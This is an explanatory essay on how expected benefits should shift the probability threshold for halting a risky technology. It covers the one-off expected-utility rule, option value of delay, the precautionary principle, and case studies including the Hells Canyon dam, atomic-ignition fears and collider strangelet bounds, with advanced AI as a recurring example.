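# How large expected benefits should shift the threshold for halting a risky technology

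## The choice between continuing and stopping

Some technologies could bring very large gains but also carry some chance of a catastrophe, meaning a very large loss that nobody can undo. Nuclear power is one example, and advanced artificial intelligence may be the largest. Whoever develops, funds or regulates such a technology has to decide at some point whether to continue or stop, usually without knowing how likely the catastrophe is. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed rules for that decision. Most agree that the expected benefits matter, but they disagree about whether larger benefits should raise or lower the threshold for stopping.

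One intuition is that a larger benefit justifies more risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (roughly, AI that far surpasses people) to heart surgery for a patient whose disease will otherwise kill them. The patient may die during the operation, sooner than the disease would have killed them. But the good years that would follow a successful operation are a reason to accept a risk of death that nobody would accept to treat a minor complaint.

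The opposite intuition is that a larger expected benefit calls for more caution, because there is more to lose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies this to people who want to hurry AI along so that humanity can settle the universe. Even if humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay, it could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct, so by their own reasoning they should be patient. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes close to holding both views in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits and that building it too fast is reckless.

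Both intuitions can be right, because they concern different quantities. A little arithmetic separates them.

### The simplest rule

The *stopping threshold* is the probability of catastrophe above which stopping is better than continuing. Raising the threshold means accepting more risk.

Take a decision that someone makes only once. Stopping is worth U0. Continuing leads either to success, worth U1, or to catastrophe, worth 0, and the probability of catastrophe is p. On average, then, continuing is worth (1 − p) × U1, and it beats stopping when

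(1 − p) × U1 > U0, or equivalently p < 1 − U0/U1.

So the stopping threshold is 1 − U0/U1. The economist Charles Jones (2023) derives it in *The A.I. Dilemma* for a planner deciding whether to adopt AI. Markus Academy (2023), summarizing a talk he gave, describes it as one minus the ratio of the utilities in the two scenarios. Bostrom's simplest model has the same form, with years of life in place of utility.

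When U0 is 100, the threshold is about 9 percent if success is worth 110, 50 percent if it is worth 200, and 99 percent if it is worth 10,000. In the last case, a decision maker who follows the rule will go ahead with something that will almost certainly destroy everything, because a 1 percent chance of 10,000 is worth as much as the 100 that stopping would keep.

Many people balk at this. One way to resist it is to deny that any outcome could be worth 10,000 when the present is worth 100. Under *bounded utility*, no outcome is worth more than a fixed maximum. If that maximum is 107, the threshold never passes about 6.5 percent, and replacing an outcome worth 106 with the best possible one raises the threshold by less than a percentage point.

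Bank failures and drug disasters, unlike extinction, leave some value behind, which raises the threshold for stopping. If the remaining value is 50, the threshold becomes (U1 − U0)/(U1 − 50). With success worth 200 and stopping worth 100, it rises from 50 to 67 percent.

Published thresholds differ widely because they depend so much on what goes into U0 and U1. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tolerates a one-off extinction risk of less than 0.28 percent at the moment AI takes over. Bostrom's simplest model gives 97 percent, and Jones gets figures across most of the range in between by varying how much people value extra consumption and longer lives.

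The rule also takes p as given. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it a fundamental mistake to picture AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since developers and governments can change that probability. He has an obvious stake in that view, but it is a fair criticism of the one-off rule. The threshold is still needed, because, as Jones points out, further delay may eventually stop lowering the risk, and somebody then has to compare the remaining risk with the gains.

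### Where the benefit enters

A benefit can affect the choice in three ways: as the reward for success, as part of what a catastrophe would destroy, and as what is lost in each year of waiting. How far a larger benefit should shift the threshold for halting depends on which of these grows.

If only the reward grows, U1 rises, U0 stays where it was, and the threshold goes up. That is the surgery intuition.

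Some of the good that people hope for doesn't depend on going ahead now, however. They may have it already, or they may be able to reach it later by a slower and safer route. A catastrophe would destroy that as well, and counting it means adding the same amount to U0 and to U1. Start with stopping worth 100 and success worth 200, and add a benefit of varying size:

| Extra benefit | Threshold if only success brings it | Threshold if stopping keeps it too |
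|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 800 | 90% | 10% |
| 9,800 | 99% | 1% |

The extra benefit is the same size in both columns, but it raises the level of risk that justifies halting if a stop would forfeit the benefit, and lowers it if the benefit would still be available afterward. People who disagree about whether a great future is a reason for boldness or for caution often disagree about which of these cases they are in.

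A stop may last only a few years, which complicates the choice. Suppose success brings 20 units of benefit a year until a fixed date 50 years away, or 1,000 in all. A year of delay loses 20 units, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least roughly 2 percentage points. Doubling the yearly benefit doesn't change this threshold, because it doubles both the loss from delay and the total at stake. If the 20 units a year instead continue for 5,000 years, the total is 100,000, and a reduction of about 0.02 percentage points is enough to justify a year's delay. The argument about galaxies has the same structure, because a very long future makes each lost year a tiny share of the total.

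Bostrom gets a different answer because he counts only people who are alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Someone who dies during the wait loses the whole benefit rather than just a year of it. A longer-lasting benefit therefore raises both the stakes and the loss from waiting, so it justifies little extra delay. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of that analysis, and says that existential risk becomes a central concern for anyone who includes them. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* comes from this choice about whom to count.

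### Putting values on outcomes

The calculations so far give *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's value to the decision maker multiplied by its probability. Utility differs from money because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot of it.

Economists describe how fast extra consumption loses value with a *risk aversion coefficient*, gamma. In the usual formula, consumption of c gives utility of c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when gamma is 1, plus a constant that sets how much better living is than dying. Suppose someone who consumes $40,000 a year, roughly the US average that Jones uses, is offered a coin toss that would either double or halve her consumption, for an average of $50,000. With a gamma of 0, she accepts. With a gamma of 1, doubling gains her exactly as much utility as halving loses, so she is indifferent. With a gamma of 2, halving hurts twice as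 much as doubling helps, so she accepts only if the chance of doubling is better than two in three.

Any gamma above 1 also puts a ceiling on utility, which explains the cap in the earlier example. Jones fits his formula to US evidence that people value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With a gamma of 2, today's average consumption has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises utility to 6.5, increasing it tenfold raises utility to 6.9, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. If the alternative is to stay at today's level forever, even infinite consumption justifies at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction.

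The *discount rate* is how much less weight benefits and harms get for each year they are delayed. At 3 percent a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for a little under a quarter of the same benefit today, and one 200 years away for about a quarter of a percent. In Bostrom's model, a higher discount rate usually favors waiting, because it shrinks the value of the centuries of life that success would add, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all its weight. It can favor moving sooner if success also makes life much better. Jones finds that for AI that raises only consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the stopping threshold, since more is then at risk.

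A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even a small rate adds up over time. In one of Jones's examples, a hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years leaves a survival chance of e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is about one in three. A pause does not always reduce the hazard to zero. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast an AI laboratory should go, separates the hazard of each new step, which ends when the laboratory pauses, from the hazard of staying at the level it has already reached, which continues. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if the protection it gives later development outweighs the danger during that month.

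To weigh deaths against money, governments use the *value of a statistical life*, the money that people or governments give up to prevent one expected death, inferred from small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value at that amount for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Jones works from about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. These figures describe how people treat small risks. Most people who would pay $142 to remove a small risk could not pay $14.2 million to escape certain death, so applying the figure to a large chance of dying requires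 an extra assumption about utility.

### The precautionary principle and the case against it

Not everyone thinks regulators should do such sums. The precautionary principle tells them to act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. Under the weak version, in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong version makes whoever wants to go ahead with an activity prove that the activity is safe. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which promotes the principle, takes its wording from the Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists. That statement calls for precautions even where cause and effect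 are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It also calls for regulators to examine the alternatives, which softens it. Read literally, though, a demand for proof of safety holds the stopping threshold close to zero however large the benefits are, because the demand does not depend on U1.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle as a truism but argues that the strong version gives no guidance, because stopping is dangerous too. A government that requires very long drug trials protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them. A country that bans nuclear plants may burn more coal. If the principle forbids every step that might do serious harm, it forbids both building the plants and banning them. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice losses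 more than *foregone benefits*, the gains lost by stopping or delaying a technology, including the lives it would have saved. *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein 2005) presents the alternative, balancing costs against benefits, as the foundation of a more principled approach.

Sunstein is right that a rule against risk cannot choose between two risks, but it doesn't follow that ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles catastrophes well. He says that a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. The expected toll is one death, and the Department of Transportation's figure values preventing it at $14.2 million, about the same as preventing one expected death on the roads. He also notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average.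 Jones's model treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equal to a 10 percent chance that everybody dies. Many people feel that the second is worse, and he accepts that adopting their view could lower the thresholds.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that because extinction, unlike a drug's side effects, is global and permanent, developers should go slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for instance below 0.001 percent per century. Permanence matters, and most of Sunstein's examples lack it. But whether 0.001 percent is a sensible stopping threshold depends, as with any other, on how long it would take to reach and what people would lose in the meantime.

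### The ten cases

The one-off rule leaves out a good deal, and the following cases illustrate what it omits. In each, someone either made the decision or modeled it with explicit numbers, and each mainly illustrates one part of the theory. The Hells Canyon dams show the value of waiting before doing something irreversible (economists call it option value). The first atomic test and the particle colliders raise the problem of fat tails, where extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average. Drugs and vaccines are unusual in having counts of both the people a treatment harmed and the people it helped. Nuclear power after Fukushima shows the losses that stopping can cause, and betting and bank capital illustrate *ruin*, a catastrophe that also ends all later chances to gain. The other four cases concern advanced AI, where most of the evidence is models and proposals because the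 outcome is still unknown.

The cases on this list are not a representative sample. In particular, nobody could have written up a case in which a technology killed everyone, so we can infer little about how safe the older gambles were from the fact that people survived them.

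## The Hells Canyon dams: irreversible building and the value of waiting

The one-off rule compares going ahead with stopping for good. In practice, people can often put off building, find out more and decide later. The outcome of a legal fight over a dam in the 1960s depended on whether the government had considered waiting at all.

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America. Its steep walls and heavy flow make it excellent for generating electricity. In 1964 the Federal Power Commission, which licensed such projects, allowed a joint venture of four private power companies to build a dam there, at High Mountain Sheep. The Interior Department had asked the commission to wait while biologists studied how to get salmon and steelhead past the dam. It had also argued that if anyone built there, it should be the federal government. Interior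 Secretary Stewart Udall took the commission to court.

In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether anyone should build the dam, though much of the argument had been about who should build it. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the commission had assumed "that this project must be built and that it must be built now." It had never found that building at once would serve the public better than building later or leaving the river alone. Yet the commission thought the region would need the power in 1970 or 1971, only a year or two before the earliest date given by Udall's department, 1972. The commission also expected the dam to damage the fish runs. The Court took no position on the merits. It sent the case back and told the commission to consider future demand for power, other ways of supplying it, and the value of a wild river.

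The commission held new hearings, but Congress settled the matter in 1975 by making the canyon a national recreation area and banning new dams there.

### What the canyon was worth

The economist John Krutilla testified at the new hearings, and *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) set out the analysis. Its main point was that the value of damming the canyon would fall over time while the value of preserving it would rise. A dam is worth only what it saves compared with the cheapest alternative, because a household gets the same electricity from a coal or nuclear plant. The cost of power from those plants had been falling by about 4.5 percent a year for two decades, and the saving would shrink with it. Nobody can produce another Hells Canyon, though, and a richer and larger population would want to visit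 it more.

The dam's benefit came to $2.9 million a year by the usual method. Allowing for progress in competing plants lowered the gross value of the dam's power by only 5 to 10 percent, but it halved the net benefit, because power from those plants cost only slightly more than power from the dam. The present value of the reduced benefit was $13.8 million at a discount rate of 9 percent.

Krutilla and Cicchetti then asked how much the wild canyon would have to be worth in its first year to match the $13.8 million. On their preferred assumptions about growing demand, each dollar of first-year benefit had a present value of about $172, so the answer was roughly $80,000. Surveys by Oregon and Idaho suggested the real figure was far higher. Krutilla and Cicchetti valued 84,000 days of fishing and other river use at $5 each, added the hunting that the dam would spoil, and reached $895,000. Someone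 using the traditional method would have compared this $895,000 with $2.9 million and built the dam.

The economists estimated the prices per day themselves, and they assumed a high rate of growth in would-be visitors, 10 percent a year for two decades. But across the discount and growth rates they tried, the first-year benefit needed to justify preserving the canyon never rose above about $147,000, so their conclusion would be wrong only if they had overstated the canyon's value sixfold. Their forecast that power would keep getting cheaper failed almost at once, when the 1973 oil shock raised energy prices. Even so, ignoring technical progress only about doubles the dam's net value, and the required benefit stays below $200,000.

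The dam would have supplied a great deal of electricity, but most of that benefit would have come from another power plant if the dam had not been built. In the one-off rule, that share belongs in U0 as well as U1.

None of this relied on the value of waiting. Krutilla and Cicchetti mention the value of keeping an option open, but leave it out because preservation came out ahead without it. In a companion article, *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) conclude that the dam should go up "immediately, if at all." They treat the trends as known, and if a dam's advantage is certain to shrink every year, delay can only make it a worse investment. But they point out that a decision to preserve the canyon could be revised if, say, energy costs stopped falling, while a decision to flood it could not. That difference matters much more when the future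 is uncertain.

### Deciding after the news arrives

Two years later, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry analyzed irreversible building under uncertainty. If nobody can undo the building, and information about its consequences is on the way, then waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. This *option value of delay*, which environmental economists also call quasi-option value, comes from being able to decide after learning more. Even a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average result, should count it.

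A small example shows where it comes from. Suppose that a project yields 10 in the present period if the planner builds it now. In the next period it turns out either well, yielding 100, or badly, yielding −200. The chance of a good result is 0.8. Building now is therefore worth

10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 50.

That is comfortably above zero, so a planner who has to choose between building now and never building should build. But suppose she can wait one period, see which way things will turn out, and build only if the news is good. She loses the 10, but she also avoids the −200:

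0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

Waiting is better by 30, even though the project passes the ordinary test.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. A planner who waits and learns gets the average of the best choice in each possible future. One who waits but learns nothing gets only the best of the average results. Writing E for the average over possible futures,

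option value = E[max(build, don't build)] − max(E[build], E[don't build]).

This is never negative, because someone who knows the outcome can always do at least as well as someone who has to guess. In the example it is 80 − 40 = 40. Subtracting the 10 lost by waiting leaves the advantage of 30.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in a 1994 book. They treat the chance to invest like a call option on a share, which is a right to buy at a set price that the holder need not use at once. Fisher argues that their option value and the environmental one are formally equivalent. The logic is the same, but the numbers can differ. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the difference between the best plan when postponement is possible (80) and the best plan when it isn't (50), which is 30. The environmental option value is the difference between waiting with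 learning (80) and waiting without it (40), which is 40. The two values are equal only when waiting would be the better choice even without learning.

The example favors waiting by assuming that a single period reveals everything. If a study never raises a false alarm but misses some bad cases, waiting still beats building now as long as the study detects more than a quarter of the bad cases. If it detects none, waiting is worth 40 and the planner should build today.

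### The bad news principle

If the later gain doubles from 100 to 200, building now is worth 130 and waiting is worth 160. The project is far more attractive than before, but waiting is still better by 30. That gap would be the same if success were worth a million, because the planner who waits collects the later gain whenever the news is good. Building now becomes the better choice only if this period's benefit rises above 40.

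Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derives this as a general rule for firms. A firm should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, delay costs 10 and the expected loss from a mistake is 0.2 × 200, or 40, so waiting is better. The size of the gains in good outcomes does not affect the timing, so a firm may be right to start a project with a small expected profit today and put off another with an enormous one. Economists call this the *bad news principle*, which Maoz traces to the journal version, Bernanke (1983).

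The principle changes how benefits affect the stopping threshold. Let p be the probability of the bad outcome. If the choice is now or never, building is better when 10 + 100(1 − p) − 200p is above zero, or when p is below about 37 percent. If the planner can wait and learn, building now is better only when 10 is more than 200p, which means that p must be below 5 percent. Changing one number at a time gives the following thresholds:

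| | Now or never | Now or after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 37% | 5% |
| Later gain doubled to 200 | 52.5% | 5% |
| Present gain doubled to 20 | 40% | 10% |
| Loss doubled to 400 | 22% | 2.5% |

The right-hand column gives the threshold for pausing, which is naturally much lower than the threshold for giving up. A planner who pauses at a 20 percent risk still expects to build four times out of five. A larger benefit makes her more willing to build eventually, but no more willing to build before she knows whether the harm would occur.

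The large eventual benefits of a technology don't justify hurrying it if people would still get them after a short delay. Those who want to hurry need to show that much would be lost during the delay or that waiting would achieve nothing useful. Bernanke explicitly addresses the second possibility, arguing that a firm has no reason to wait if its uncertainty isn't going to shrink soon. This matters for technologies whose dangers show up only in use, because a planner may learn more by adopting them gradually than by waiting.

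### When stopping is hard to undo

In the example so far, the planner loses only one period's benefit by waiting. Real pauses can do more lasting damage, as engineers find other jobs, suppliers close and licenses lapse. If these further losses exceed 30, on top of the 10 lost by waiting, the planner should build now.

The size of the later gain matters again if a pause might become permanent. If there is a 10 percent chance that a paused project never restarts, the threshold for pausing rises from 5 to about 9.5 percent. Doubling the later gain then raises it to about 13.6 percent, because waiting puts part of that gain at risk. The same happens if the gain shrinks during the delay, or if some of the people it would have helped die before it arrives. The bad news principle therefore holds only to the extent that waiting preserves the gain.

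The dam's opponents had an advantage because their choice was easier to reverse. A later Congress could repeal the 1975 law that ended the plan, and the site would still be there. Restoring a flooded canyon and its salmon runs would be much harder. With other risks, it can be difficult to say which choice is the irreversible one. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the fact that most investment is a sunk cost, money that a firm can't get back by changing its mind. That applies equally to a power company's dam and to the equipment a company buys to comply with a safety rule. The OECD also says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible.

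Climate policy is the standard example. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before all the evidence is in. But a country that builds expensive equipment to cut emissions, and then learns that warming is milder than it feared, can't get its money back. The economist Charles Kolstad modeled this in 1996 by assuming that a country can never relax its emission controls once it adopts them. Under that assumption, the prospect of learning more became a reason to cut emissions less at first. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't favor the cautious option, and the planner has to judge which mistake would be larger and harder to correct.

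### When the prospect of learning justifies caution

Even when only the damage is irreversible, the dam example is also simpler than many real cases. The dam was a yes-or-no decision, whereas many risks accumulate gradually. The planner valued every unit of benefit equally, but a society that has already suffered losses minds the next one more.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study such a case to see whether economic theory supports the precautionary principle. They imagine two societies that consume something useful but possibly toxic. Both face the same risk, and the eventual damage in each depends on how much it consumes over two periods. The societies differ only in that one expects scientists to learn more about the danger before the second period. They ask whether that society should consume less now.

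The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much of the substance the society should consume now. Better science will let the society cut back later if the substance proves dangerous and enjoy it freely if it doesn't. This improves its future on average, so it can worry less today. But its future also becomes more variable, because it will react strongly to whatever the scientists find. People who respond to an uncertain future by keeping more in reserve have what economists call *prudence*, which in this model means consuming less of the substance now.

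Caution is the better choice only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. Prudence here measures how much uncertainty about the future adds to the value of savings. In the usual formula with coefficient gamma, risk aversion at consumption c is gamma/c and prudence is (gamma + 1)/c. Prudence is therefore more than twice risk aversion when gamma + 1 exceeds 2 × gamma, which means gamma is below 1.

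Gollier and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example. When gamma is 0.5, the prospect of good information lowers first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When gamma is 1, it changes nothing, and when gamma is 2, it raises consumption. They then add irreversibility by assuming the society can't remove the toxic substance faster than it decays naturally. Consumption then falls below 2 when gamma is 0.5. When gamma is 1, the society also cuts back if it expects to learn enough. When gamma is 2, the two effects oppose each other, so more information can raise or lower consumption.

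The result holds for a standard family of utility functions. For other utility functions, it holds when the risk is small or has two possible outcomes. Otherwise, the prospect of learning can shift the decision in either direction, depending on the risk.

It is doubtful whether gamma is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and many climate models have used 1, which may explain why learning made so little difference in them. Jones's examples for AI include a gamma of 2, which makes his planner very wary of extinction. In the model of Gollier and colleagues, the same gamma means that people who expect better science should be a little less careful in the meantime, unless irreversibility outweighs this effect. These results are compatible, because Jones asks how much risk to accept, while Gollier and colleagues ask whether expecting to learn should change what people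 do today.

Economists still disagree about how much weight to put on these exceptions. Gollier and Treich say that the general advice to stay flexible under uncertainty has a weak economic basis, since other effects can cancel it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the advice is valid more widely than most of the literature recognizes, but finds that it fails when people strongly resist shifting consumption from one period to another. In the usual formula, a high gamma represents that resistance, so both sides find that the advice fails under roughly the same conditions. A planner with such preferences may still have good reason to wait, but she needs to know how bad the irreversible loss could be, not just that more evidence is coming.

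## The first atomic test and particle colliders: a very small chance of total loss

The loss from damming Hells Canyon would have been certain but limited to one gorge. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb, and later those who ran particle colliders, faced a possible loss of everyone on Earth, with a probability so small that most of them thought it was zero. They could not measure this risk by repeating the experiment many times and counting the disasters, so they had to rely on calculations.

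### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy released set off more fusion nearby, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, did a quick calculation and found the idea "incredibly unlikely," as he recalled in a 1991 interview reprinted in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023).

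Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. A reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. Where they were unsure, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided hard enough. They compared the energy produced with the energy that electrons in the hot air would radiate away, and the losses were greater at every temperature. In a comment that Horgan reprints, the historian Alex Wellerstein says that the ratio of losses to gains was lowest at tens of billions of degrees, where it was about 1.6. The bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 meters in radius to that temperature.

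A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin, although the pessimistic assumptions mean the actual margin was wider. The three physicists concluded that their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. A group under Gregory Breit repeated the analysis in 1951 and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that a runaway reaction in the ocean would need a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the real ocean contains.

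The danger did not exist, but that does not settle whether the Manhattan Project had checked well enough before the test. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the worry seriously, but points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that they had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He compares their calculation with one for the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The designers of that bomb had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion, but they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, and the yield was three times what they had predicted.

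### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which he told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million. Calculation put the chance slightly lower, so the project went on.

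The second half of that story is almost certainly wrong. The physicist Adrian Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When he asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton.

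Bethe is not an ideal witness, since his statements grew more certain over the years. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely," and Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken." By the 1970s he was writing that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities. Compton lived for three years after Buck's article, and Kent knows of no attempt by him to correct it. Kent infers that Compton did consider three in a million roughly the highest acceptable risk. That inference seems fair, even though the claim that somebody calculated the actual risk does not hold up.

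Three in a million is a very strict threshold for stopping. Under the one-off rule, it means that having the bomb made the future only three parts in a million better. Compton apparently did rank the outcomes that way, because he told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. But the limit is hard to justify by counting only the people then alive. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day. At that rate, shortening the war by a few hours would have made up for the risk, leaving aside the people the bombs killed. Compton's limit makes more sense if he was also thinking of everyone who might live later.

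### Colliders and cosmic rays

The next scare of this kind began in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. A letter to *Scientific American* asked whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another hypothetical danger, the *strangelet*, a lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could absorb nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek called this implausible, but his reassurance seems to have started a new fear, as Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*.

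Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to review the dangers. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they concluded that gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to create a black hole. They also considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, destroying the universe as we know it. Here they used evidence from *cosmic rays*, fast particles from space that have been colliding for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions of iron nuclei have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If none of the natural collisions caused a disaster, the chance that one of RHIC's would is at most about 2 × 10¹¹ divided by 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Heavy nuclei like gold are rarer in cosmic rays, so for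 them the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

One difficulty with this argument is that if space had decayed here, nobody would be alive to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this in 2005 by using the date the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, observers would most likely find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years.

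The Moon provides the evidence on strangelets. It has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays have hit its iron-bearing soil directly for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that 10²⁸ iron nuclei have struck iron there at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. A strangelet made on the Moon would usually fly off so fast that it would be smashed to pieces, so they counted only one collision in a million. That left 10²² collisions without a disaster, which puts the chance per collision below about 10⁻²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the chance of a disaster.

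The answer depends heavily on which lunar collisions are similar enough to count:

| Collisions that count as equivalent | Number on the Moon so far | Bound on disaster over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 |
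| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | none |

Jaffe and colleagues favored the first row, because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough. But they relied mainly on theoretical arguments that each step of the disaster was unlikely. One deliberately high estimate put the chance that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet at 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

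Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, physicists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wanted a bound that did not depend on theories of how strangelets form. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), they pointed to a gap in the lunar argument. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive, whereas one made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon might never do so. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and the stars would later explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of producing such a strangelet to about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

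That argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues thought this scenario highly contrived, and added that finding a case a bound doesn't cover does not make the disaster any more likely. But they conceded that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory bound.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised the problem again at higher energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin for its heavy-ion experiment was about 50,000 times smaller than for RHIC, which would weaken the bound to roughly 1 in 1,000. They recommended finding a better argument, and noted that counting iron collisions would improve the margin by a factor of about 100 billion. CERN's 2008 safety review estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs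 on Earth. For black holes, Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano had to answer the objection about slow products again. They argued that a black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even fast-moving black holes, yet astronomers can see very old examples of both kinds of star.

### Expected deaths

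A 1-in-50-million chance would be an excellent safety record for most things. If the accident in question would kill 300 people, it means 0.000006 expected deaths. Kent objected that the same number means something quite different when everyone would die. With the six billion people then alive,

6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

The weakest numerical bound from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be far smaller or zero. But the physicists had presented the bounds as reassuring enough on their own, and few people would approve an experiment on the grounds that it would kill no more than 120 bystanders on average.

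Some of the reassurance was mistaken. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound amounts to a risk of 1 in 500 million a year, which gives a 63 percent chance (1 − e⁻¹) of destroying the Earth within 500 million years. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent complained, the reviewers tightened the calculation, dropped the remark and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understands it, the US government had already authorized the experiments, partly because of the original version.

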